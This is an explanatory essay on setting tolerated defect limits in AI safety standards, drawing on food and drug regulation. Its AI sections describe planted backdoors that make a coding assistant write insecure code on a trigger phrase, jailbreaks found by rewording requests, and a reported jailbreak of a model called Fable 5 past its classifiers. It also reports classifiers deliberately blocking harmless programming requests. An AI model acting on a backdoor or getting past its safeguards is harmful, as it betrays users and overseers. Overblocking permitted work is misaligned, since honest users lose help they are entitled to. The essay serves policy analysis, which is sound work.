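# Setting tolerated residual defect rates in AI safety standards

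## Defects that cannot be fully removed, in food and in AI models

Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Food Defect Levels Handbook*, peanut butter counts as adulterated if it contains an average of 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams. Insects live among crops and in storehouses, and keeping out every trace of them would cost growers and factories too much to make economic sense. The FDA therefore accepts small amounts of such defects if they pose no health hazard, and sets a limit on them.

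AI models also have defects that developers can make rarer, in some cases much rarer, but don't know how to rule out. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recite passages from the text it was trained on, occasionally give a dangerous answer that its training was supposed to prevent, or contain a hidden behavior that someone planted. Anyone writing a safety standard for AI models therefore has to decide, as FDA did for peanut butter, how much of a defect to accept and how to check whether a product stays within that limit.

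### Limits, action levels and zero tolerance

A residual defect is an unwanted property that remains in a product after all reasonable efforts to remove it. A limit is the highest amount or rate of a defect that a standard tolerates. US food law uses a related term, "action level", for the amount of a contaminant at or above which the regulator may treat the food as adulterated. For example, if the action level is an average of 30 insect fragments, an average of 29 is within the limit and 30 is not.

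FDA also has action levels for poisons. *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances in Human Food* (2000) sets the level for aflatoxin, a poison that molds produce, at 20 parts per billion in peanuts and peanut products, so a jar of peanut butter has to meet both this level and the one for natural defects. The rule for poisons, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations), and the rule for natural defects, reproduced in FindLaw's *Defect action levels*, both require manufacturers to reduce contamination to the lowest level currently feasible, even when a product is already below the action level. FDA also forbids producers from blending a bad lot (a batch judged by a single test result) with a clean one to make it pass.

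Under a zero-tolerance rule, any detected amount of a defect is a violation. The US applies such a rule to *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can cause a deadly infection, in certain foods. Testers must find none in any 25-gram sample, as Lijana explains in *Listeria-related Regulations, FDA & USDA*. A food can pass this test and still contain the bacterium. If it contained one bacterium per kilogram, a single 25-gram sample would miss it about 39 times in 40. Every test has a detection limit, the smallest amount or rate it can reliably find, and a zero-tolerance rule is only as strict as that limit. For poisons without an action level, FDA may act at the smallest detectable amount, so the default is close to zero tolerance.

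### Amount, rate and risk

Arguments about limits often confuse how much of a defect a product contains, how often or how strongly the defect shows in use, and how much harm follows. In a glazed mug, the amount is the lead in the glaze, and what shows in use is the lead that leaches out. FDA sets its action level on the leached lead, at 0.5 micrograms per milliliter of test liquid for cups and mugs. The harm depends on who drinks. For silver-plated vessels, the level is 7 micrograms per milliliter, averaged over six pieces, for those intended for adults, and 0.5 in any one of six pieces for those intended for infants and children.

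The amount of Listeria found in a food can be a poor guide to the risk, because the bacterium grows in some foods and not in others. In *Criteria for Listeria monocytogenes in ready to eat foods*, Food Standards Australia New Zealand, the two countries' joint food regulator, requires that Listeria be undetectable in 25 grams of any ready-to-eat food in which it will grow. The regulator accepts occasional low levels in foods where it cannot grow, because a small number of bacteria does not make the food unsafe if it stays small.

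The same three quantities exist for AI models, where they can lie much further apart than in a mug.

### Three defects of AI models

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the word "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" after "The dog barked at the". Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This choice is often partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

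A model memorizes training text when it stores the text in a way that lets someone extract an exact or near-exact copy. This happens when training makes one continuation far more likely than all the others. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95 percent of the time. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download from Meta, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always chose the most likely next token. The model continued with the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and they extracted an effectively verbatim copy of the book from the same model. A student who pastes in the first lines of a famous novel and asks for a continuation in that style may get the novel's actual next page.

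*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements showing that models memorize more when they are larger and when a text recurs more often in the training data. A developer cannot simply cut out a memorized passage afterwards because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, even the people who build a model typically do not know exactly what it retains or where in the weights it is stored.

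A model can also memorize a passage and practically never output it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probability that a model generates passages from its training text with the probability that it generates similar text it was not trained on. They counted a passage as memorized only if its probability exceeded a threshold set using the unseen text. For Llama 3.1 70B and books, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ down to 10⁻²⁷. A passage just above the lowest threshold counts as memorized, but at a billion attempts a day it would appear about once in three quadrillion years. A model with many such passages could therefore fail a standard that limits how much text it stores, yet pass one that limits how often it recites that text. A company can widen this gap by filtering its chatbot's responses, which reduces how often memorized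 text appears but not how much the model has memorized.

An unsafe output is a response that breaks a stated safety rule, as judged by a human or a judge model (an AI model that classifies another model's responses as safe or unsafe). Suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. It declines nearly every time but writes the email once in several thousand attempts.

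That remainder comes from how safety training works. A developer trains the model on examples of good responses, or rewards the responses that people prefer, and unsafe responses become less probable. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe this as a reweighting. If p(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x before safety training, the probability afterwards has the form

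p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · w(x, y) / Z(x)

where the weight w is small for unsafe responses and larger for good ones, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take a model that answers some prompt unsafely 20 percent of the time, and suppose training cuts the weight of those answers to a thousandth of the weight of safe ones. The new rate is 0.0002 / 0.8002, or about 1 in 4,000. As long as w stays above zero, no response that was possible before becomes impossible. Another line of research, which *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reviews, holds that safety training can take a shortcut and shape mainly the first few tokens of a response. On that account, a response that happens to start off compliant may well continue that way.

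The formula shows only that the rate is above zero, and a rate of 1 in 10³⁰ would hardly matter. Measured rates are much higher. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick them. When the researchers took the most likely token at every step, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful response to one request (0.3 percent). When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 17.9 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6 to 74 percent.

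Some of this rise may come from the judge model. A judge that raises one false alarm per 100,000 responses would wrongly flag about a tenth of the requests if it checked 10,000 responses to each. But if it errs about equally often on all five models, false alarms cannot account for most of the 74 percent, since Olmo's total was 17.9 percent. Angell and colleagues call the underlying quantity query risk, the probability that a response sampled from the model for a given prompt is unsafe.

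Commercial services put filters on top of safety training. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarizes the International AI Safety Report's assessment that many safeguards are improving but current risk management remains fallible.

A backdoor is hidden behavior, planted through training data or weights, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but leave a security hole whenever a file contains a certain odd phrase. An attacker who knows that developers collect training text from the web could have published pages that pair the phrase with faulty code, and the developer may have screened the data carefully and still missed them. The phrase never comes up in ordinary use, so the defect rate there is zero, but that is not evidence of low risk because the attacker can use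 the phrase to cause harm at will.

### Where the comparison with food breaks down

Insect fragments get into peanut butter by chance, and the people eating it can't raise the odds of finding one, whereas a model's user can raise the odds of an unsafe output by repeating or rewording a request. If the query risk of a prompt is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one unsafe output in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 attempts. Rewording can work faster. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, and a user who is trying to get one will keep the version that works best. Such searches often produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. An attacker who planted a backdoor doesn't need to search, because they already know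 the trigger.

This can make averages misleading. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the bad behavior. A failure rate averaged over ordinary prompts can look fine while the worst prompts fail regularly, much as blending a dirty lot of food into clean ones hides the dirt. Food suppliers also cheat, and FDA calls their deliberate use of cheaper substitutes economic adulteration, but the person eating the food cannot bring about a defect the way a user can by prompting a model.

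The other difference is that lots of peanut butter vary, while a developer serves or distributes the same model weights to everybody. A peanut butter producer can recall a bad lot and leave the rest on the shelf, but a defect in a model's weights reaches every user. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports very large memorized portions of some well-known books in Llama 3 models that millions of people download and use. A prompt that extracts a passage for one user will usually extract it for others who run the same model with the same settings.

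At large scale, even a low defect rate produces harmful outputs regularly. Angell and colleagues calculate that if a service gets a million queries a day and one in a million produces a harmful output, there will be one a day on average. People send language models billions of queries daily, and at that rate a billion queries would produce a thousand harmful outputs. According to Jones and colleagues, a typical safety test contains hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of that size would almost certainly produce no harmful outputs at that rate. Copying does help the tester in one respect, because whoever has examined one copy has examined them all, at least until the developer changes the model, whereas a food inspector has to keep sampling new lots.

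### The steps of setting a limit

A regulator or standards body that sets a limit has five things to do, in this order:

1. Decide between zero and a number. Choosing a number means accepting some risk openly, as the quality manager Peter Overbosch stressed in Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Management* (2013).

2. Choose the number. For lead in baby food, FDA considers the health risk, the amounts already in the food supply and what industry can achieve, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food*. Some laws skip this step and require an "acceptable" risk without a number.

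3. Design a test that shows whether a product meets the limit. For a model, this includes deciding which prompts to send, how many responses to sample from each, and who or what judges them.

4. Check suppliers. Many companies build their products on a model or on training data from somebody else, and the defects come along.

5. Enforce the limit, and revise it when methods of preventing or detecting the defect improve.

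## Choosing between a limit of zero and a number

In practice, meeting a limit of zero for a defect only means that a particular test found none in a particular sample, though the limit looks stricter than one that tolerates a little.

Food Safety News' *Researchers say zero risk not possible in food safety* reports an example from Marcel Zwietering and three other researchers. A factory makes 100,000 chocolate bars a day, 10 of which contain a single cell of Salmonella. The factory tests five bars a day with a method that never makes errors. It will find a contaminated bar about once every five and a half years, and on all other days its test results will meet a limit of zero. About one in 400 people who eat a contaminated bar will fall ill, which amounts to about nine people a year, or 50 between one positive test and the next.

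The factory tests five bars, but its customers eat far more. Health authorities can now sequence the genomes of bacteria from patients and trace a few scattered cases to one product, even if the contamination was too rare for the producer's tests to find. The researchers expect this gap between what producers and authorities can detect to cause legal disputes for decades.

### How better instruments tighten a zero limit

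For most veterinary drugs, the European Union sets a maximum residue that meat, fish or milk may contain. In 1990 it drew up a list of drugs for which regulators could not establish any safe level. Farmers could not give these drugs to food animals, and any detectable residue was a violation. One was chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that in rare cases stops a patient's bone marrow from making blood cells. When inspectors found traces of it in Asian shrimp in 2001, the EU blocked imports of the products concerned, and some member countries had food destroyed.

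Hanekamp and Kwakman (2004), in *Beyond zero tolerance*, argued that the rule had become far stricter without any legislator deciding to tighten it. They quoted a European Commission paper according to which laboratories could find residues of around 1 milligram per kilogram in the mid-1960s and could often find 1 nanogram per kilogram, a millionth as much, by 2004. The same amount of residue could be legal one year and illegal the next because a laboratory had bought more sensitive equipment. The health benefit of the added strictness was probably tiny. The Dutch public health institute estimated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, eating the contaminated shrimp added a cancer risk at least 5,000 times smaller than one in a million.

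Kwakman was president of the seafood importers' association that paid for the paper. The authors argued that chloramphenicol could get into food from soil and from human medicine, but an expert committee of two UN agencies found no evidence that soil produces detectable amounts. Their case was stronger for semicarbazide, which laboratories treated as proof that a farmer had used nitrofurans, another banned group of drugs, but which turned out to come from the plastic seals in jar lids as well.

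The EU kept the bans but gave inspectors a number, the "reference point for action". Food with a residue at or above this point may not be sold. Food below it may be sold, but the authorities must still investigate whether somebody used the drug illegally. For chloramphenicol, the EU first used 0.3 micrograms per kilogram, and Commission Regulation 2019/1871 lowered this to 0.15 from November 2022. The number still depends on what laboratories can measure, but it now changes by a published decision, which gave producers three years' notice for chloramphenicol. The arrangement also keeps the absolute ban on farmers using the drug separate from the limit on residues in food.

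### The Delaney clause

The best-known zero limit in US food law covers substances that companies add on purpose. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives are safe. A clause named after Representative James Delaney banned any amount of an additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. Congress put the same clause into the law on color additives in 1960.

The clause was easier to defend when chemists could detect only fairly large amounts of a substance and knew of few carcinogens. As measurements and animal tests improved, it applied to more substances at lower doses. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, then the only widely available sugar substitute, after rats on very high doses developed bladder tumors. Congress responded to a public outcry by suspending the ban and requiring a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumors arose in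 a way that does not apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

The FDA then tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the clause, under the principle *de minimis non curat lex* (the law does not concern itself with trifles). It approved two dyes for cosmetics and put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but struck down the approvals because Congress had left the agency no discretion. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court applied the same reasoning to four pesticides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed in processed food.

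For pesticides, the clause could make food less safe. It blocked new products with a slight cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed on the market, and it covered residues that became concentrated in processed food but not the same residues on raw fruit and vegetables. In 1987, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, calculated that applying a small permitted risk to old and new pesticides in all food would remove more of the estimated cancer risk than applying a zero limit only to processed food.

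The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the residue, including through drinking water and home use. This standard allows a limit above zero but leaves EPA to determine the number.

The clause still applies to food and color additives. In January 2025, FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. That may be a reasonable outcome for a dye, since other colors are available, but a farmer who loses a pesticide may lose part of the crop.

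### Listeria under two limits

The US rule allows no detectable Listeria in a 25-gram sample of ready-to-eat food. The EU allows many such foods to contain up to 100 colony-forming units per gram, or 2,500 in a sample of that size. A colony-forming unit is a bacterium or clump of bacteria that grows into a visible colony in the laboratory.

There are good arguments for a limit of zero on Listeria in food. The infection kills about one in six of the people who fall ill with it and can end a pregnancy. The bacterium grows in the refrigerator, so food with a harmless number of bacteria on the day of the test may have a dangerous number two weeks later. No one has established a dose that is safe for the most vulnerable people. A limit of zero is also easy to enforce, and it gives factories a reason to keep the bacterium out of the building altogether.

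One argument for a number is that risk depends on the dose. A 2004 risk assessment by the UN's food and health agencies concluded that nearly all cases come from food with high counts, which would fail either limit. At low doses, risk assessors usually assume that risk is proportional to the number of bacteria eaten. On that assumption, one serving with a million bacteria per gram is as dangerous as 10,000 servings with 100 per gram, so inspectors prevent more cases by finding that one serving than by looking for traces in the others. A limit of zero can also discourage testing, because a producer who tests more will find more bacteria, and each finding can mean a recall.

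Outcome data do not show whether a limit of zero prevents more illness than a number. In the US, Tappero and colleagues (1995) found that listeriosis fell from 7.9 cases per million people in 1989 to 4.4 in 1993, after regulators began enforcing zero tolerance. But in the same years the industry cleaned up its plants and doctors began warning pregnant women about risky foods, so the limit cannot explain the whole decline. The EU counted 2,952 confirmed cases in 2023, or 6.6 per million people, about twice the reported US rate. Europeans are older on average and eat more smoked fish and soft cheese, and countries differ in how thoroughly they look for cases. The gap is therefore poor evidence that zero tolerance helps, though it is compatible with a benefit.

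The EU rule uses both kinds of limit. Food for infants must have no detectable Listeria in ten samples of 25 grams. For other foods in which the bacterium can grow, producers may use the limit of 100 only if they can show that the count will stay below it until the end of the shelf life. If they cannot, the limit is zero. Until July 1, 2026, this zero limit applied only before the food left the producer's control, so inspectors who found a small number of bacteria in a shop had no clear basis to act. Commission Regulation 2024/2895 extended the zero limit to the whole shelf life.

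### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how to respond to a single known jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had released to the public on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to everyone else with stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request or response if it looks like a dangerous use.

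Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on June 11. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

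The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

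Officials gave several reasons. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Bessent was concerned that cyberattacks with a Mythos-class model could threaten the financial system. Another official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with the company.

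Some of this is reasonable even if one disagrees with the order. Officials had just learned of a flaw in the safeguards that kept an unusually dangerous capability from the public, and the company assuring them that the flaw was small was also selling the product. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a quick fix would have prevented the affair.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had not produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities. The company argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the industry standard, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic's later tests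 supported its view of the severity, since every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Those tests were not independent, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, also judged the government's response out of proportion to the report.

It is uncertain how close the government came to demanding zero jailbreaks. Sacks says it wanted one jailbreak fixed. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, a much larger demand. They add that many security experts say all AI models are open to some form of jailbreak and no technical fix is known. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling for the restrictions to be reversed. The signatories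 mainly worried that developers would now remove abilities that defenders need to find and repair flaws.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why the experts are probably right. A model learns which requests to answer and which to refuse from a finite set of examples. More and better examples make it more accurate, but it will always misclassify some requests. Recent results also show that a test that finds no jailbreaks guarantees little. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts on its defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a stronger method of searching for them. In April it found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. GPT-5.5 is a different model with different defenses, so the January result may well have been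 sound. But, as with drug residues, a result of "none found" depends on the test methods available at the time.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it finds, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.

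None of these terms requires safeguards to be impossible to bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It still says that making any model immune to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". If 1 percent of attempts got through at random, about 300 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

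Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many harmless requests on purpose, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. The new classifier that brought the improvement flags ordinary programming and debugging more often. A developer can get closer to a defect rate of zero by widening the safety margin, but doing so blocks more harmless requests from honest users.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

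| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
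| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for instance if no fix is in sight, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The Amazon finding would probably have scored at or near the bottom under this rule, because weaker models could do the same.

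The draft illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore becomes more lenient as the tools on the market improve, whereas the EU's zero limit for drug residues became stricter as instruments improved. This makes sense for measuring how much one jailbreak adds to the danger. But because the baseline includes competitors' models, an entire industry could become more dangerous while each new jailbreak still scores low.

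CNAS proposes similar axes but wants government agencies to reproduce each jailbreak and judge its severity, with responses ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. This would address the complaint that developers grade their own defects. Whether developers or agencies do the grading, someone still has to decide how severe a known jailbreak can be before the model must go offline.

### When zero is the right limit

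Whether the harm shrinks with the amount matters more to this choice than severity, the usual argument for zero. Listeria is deadly, but the EU can justify a nonzero limit for many foods because a hundred bacteria are far less dangerous than a million. A working plan for an attack on a power grid does its damage the first time someone obtains it. Making such an output a thousand times rarer helps, but less than it would with bacteria, because an attacker can repeat the request.

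The argument for a limit of zero is stronger when a defect can only be deliberate. If no honest process leaves a substance in food, any amount is evidence that somebody cheated, as with melamine, an industrial chemical that fraudsters added to milk to make it seem richer in protein. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor that someone planted in a model, but not to memorized text or most unsafe outputs. The semicarbazide in the jar lids shows why it is important to check for innocent sources before concluding that somebody cheated.

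The downsides of a zero limit include what people lose and any harm from what they use instead. People lose little by giving up a red dye, but a strict zero limit for pesticides kept worse ones in use. Similarly, a version of Fable 5 that refused all security work would leave defenders without its help while attackers turned to other models.

A limit of zero also requires a way to check for absence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so no one can establish by testing prompts that a model never gives an unsafe output. A legal limit of zero would then mean "none found so far", and the developer who searched least would find it easiest to comply. Other things can be checked completely, such as whether any file on a forbidden list is in the training data, or whether a developer has responded to every confirmed jailbreak above a certain severity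 by a deadline. A standard can demand zero for these and set a number for the model's behavior, much as the EU bans the use of chloramphenicol outright but gives its inspectors a residue threshold of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram.

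## Choosing the number

A regulator that tolerates some amount of a defect has to defend that amount against people who want it ten times lower or higher. Regulators of food, drugs, water and air usually justify the amount on one of four grounds: how much harm it does, what producers already achieve, what they could achieve at a reasonable cost, or how much risk anyone should have to accept. Many limits rest on more than one of these. Each ground requires different data, and for AI models some of those data are much harder to get than others.

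### Working back from harm

Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it. Some are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and may therefore cause cancer. Drug regulators and the drug industry agree on technical rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose M7 guideline covers these impurities. FDA's *M7(R1) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* generally allows patients on long-term treatment to take in up to 1.5 micrograms a day of a mutagenic impurity that nobody has tested for causing cancer. ICH ties this amount to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, on top of the existing risk of more than 1 in 3.

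Some chemicals are too potent for this default, and regulators calculate a separate limit for each from animal experiments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to do so for NDMA, a by-product that turned up in the blood pressure drug valsartan in 2018 and led to recalls. EMA's *Sartans Article 31 referral* (2019) gives the calculation:

1. Start from the TD50, the daily dose at which half the animals develop tumors over a lifetime. For NDMA in rats, it is 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

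2. Assume that risk is proportional to dose. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50,000 times smaller than a risk of 1 in 2, so divide the TD50 by 50,000. The result is 1.92 nanograms per kilogram.

3. Multiply by a body weight of 50 kilograms. The limit is 96 nanograms a day.

The general formula is

limit = TD50 / 50,000 × 50 kg

EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Addendum* (2023) calls the 50 kilograms arbitrary. Similar calculations often use 60 or 70, and the lower weight adds some safety.

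A patient on the highest dose of valsartan takes 320 milligrams a day, so the drug may contain up to 0.3 parts per million of NDMA. For its worst case, EMA assumed that each tablet contained 24.1 micrograms, about 250 times the limit, and that risk depends on the total NDMA a patient takes in over the years. Under these assumptions, taking such tablets for six years would cause 21.5 additional cancers per 100,000 patients, or about 1 in 5,000.

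No experiment has confirmed the straight line from 1 in 2 down to 1 in 100,000. According to Medicines for Europe's *Review of Nitrosamine drug substance related impurities in Pharma report* (2023), the underlying studies often have 50 rodents per dose or fewer, and a group of that size cannot reveal a risk of even 1 in 1,000. Other ways of extending the same kind of data to low doses give other limits for NDMA:

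| Starting point | Assumption about low doses | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Dose that causes tumors in half the rats | Risk is proportional to dose | 96 ng |
| Dose that almost certainly causes tumors in no more than 10 percent of rats | Risk is proportional to dose | 145–215 ng |
| Dose that almost certainly causes tumors in no more than 10 percent of rats | There is a threshold below which NDMA adds no risk | 5,800 ng |

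The last figure comes from *Risk characterization of N-nitrosodimethylamine in pharmaceuticals*, which divides the starting dose by a safety factor of 250 instead of extrapolating the risk along a straight line. A threshold below which the chemical does no harm is plausible, because the body can break down small amounts of some mutagens or repair the damage they do, but EMA judged the scientific debate still open. The choice of animal also affects the limit. For NDEA, a related impurity, monkey data gave a limit of 7.2 nanograms and rat data gave 26.5. Although monkeys may resemble humans more, EMA used the rat data because some of the monkey groups had only three animals.

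In the guideline, ICH calls the link between its default limit and a cancer risk "a highly hypothetical concept" and expects the true risk to be much lower. A strict limit can also do harm. Medicines for Europe, which represents manufacturers, complains that recalls over such limits have left some patients without treatment. ICH adjusts the risk it accepts to the drug's benefit. In early trials, when no one knows whether a drug works, it accepts a risk of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, and it exempts drugs for advanced cancer from the guideline.

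To derive a limit for an AI model in the same way, a standards body would need to know how much harm follows from a given rate of unsafe outputs. Take a chatbot that sometimes writes a fraudulent email when someone asks for one. If it handles N queries a year, a share r of them produce such an email, and each email has a probability p of causing a loss that would not have happened otherwise, the expected number of victims is N × r × p. A regulator willing to tolerate H victims a year would set the limit at

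r = H / (N × p)

Suppose N is a billion and H is 10. If one email in 100 harms someone, the limit on r is 1 in a million. If one in 100,000 does, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The developer knows N and can estimate r by testing, but hardly anyone knows p. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that data from past incidents are scarce, so estimates of the risk from advanced AI rest mostly on modeling and expert judgment.

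Disagreement about the effects of low doses of NDMA changes the limit by a factor of 60, even though toxicologists have measured the dose at which half the rats fall ill. For most harms from AI, there is no dose-response curve. Researchers can measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task by asking volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in, some with the model and some without. This gives them one point on the curve, for one model and one kind of user. Even a full curve might soon be out of date, because the number of victims also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere and how well their targets defend themselves.

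### What producers already achieve

The FDA's limits on insect fragments can't be based on a calculation of harm, because the agency sets them only for defects that pose no health hazard. Chocolate may contain twice as many fragments per gram as peanut butter before it reaches its limit, and ground cinnamon almost 27 times as many. The fragments are no safer in one food than in another, so the difference presumably reflects how clean growers and processors can reasonably keep each food.

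Producers might treat such a limit as permission to let their food get as dirty as it allows. According to the FDA handbook, average amounts are much lower than the action levels, and two rules help keep them there. The FDA can act against poor manufacturing practice even if the food is below its action level, and producers may not dilute a bad lot by blending it with cleaner food.

Inspectors therefore need to tell poor practice from bad luck. FDA's *Identification of Entomological Filth Elements Isolated from Food Samples During Filth Analyses* (2023) asks laboratories to identify insects as precisely as they can, to the species if possible. Some species attack crops in the field, where a few insects are unavoidable. Others attack stored food, and their presence suggests a problem in the warehouse.

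Harm alone gives no workable limit for lead in baby food, because no amount is known to be safe for children and crops take up lead from the soil. In January 2025 the FDA set action levels of 10 parts per billion for most processed baby food and 20 for dry infant cereals and single-ingredient root vegetables (Covington, *FDA Finalizes Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food*, 2025). FDA's *Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food* (2025) calls these levels "achievable", which in practice means that most products already met them.

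To set the limits, a regulator measures lead in several hundred jars of baby food from shops and finds the level that, say, 95 percent of jars of each food do not exceed. If that level is 9 parts per billion for fruit and 19 for carrots, the regulator rounds up to limits of 10 and 20. (These figures are only illustrative.) Carrots get the higher limit because they contain more lead, although lead from carrots is no less harmful to a child.

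Under a limit like this, most products pass. WFTV's *Consumer Reports tests baby food; says it found microplastics* (September 2026) reported that 96 percent of the baby foods Consumer Reports tested met thresholds for heavy metals, though these may not be the FDA's thresholds. A high pass rate can mean either that an industry's products are clean or that the limit is lenient.

The weakness of this approach is that an industry in which everyone performs badly gets a lax limit. Some regulators have set stricter limits. When the FDA proposed a limit of 100 parts per billion for inorganic arsenic in infant rice cereal in 2016, only 47 percent of the samples in its most recent survey met it. By 2018, 76 percent did. Parents and journalists were also pressing the companies, so the proposal may not explain all of the improvement, but it shows that a limit can be achievable before most producers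 have achieved it. For many toxic air pollutants, the Clean Air Act of 1990 goes further and requires existing plants to at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent of their industry.

Achievability is the only one of the four grounds that a standards body could use today to set a limit for unsafe outputs. This requires results from many models on the same test, and public benchmarks already provide some. AILuminate, for example, bases several of its grades on how a model compares with reference models. But the resulting limit could be very lax. Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful response to most of the requests that Angell and colleagues repeated to it, so a limit that most similar models could meet would offer little reassurance.

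Another problem is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The 95th percentile of five developers means little, and each developer knows that an unusually good result may tighten the limit it faces next year. Using the best performer as the benchmark, as the Clean Air Act does, would give developers with worse results a reason to improve. But the best performer would have to be a useful model, since a chatbot that refuses every request has no unsafe outputs.

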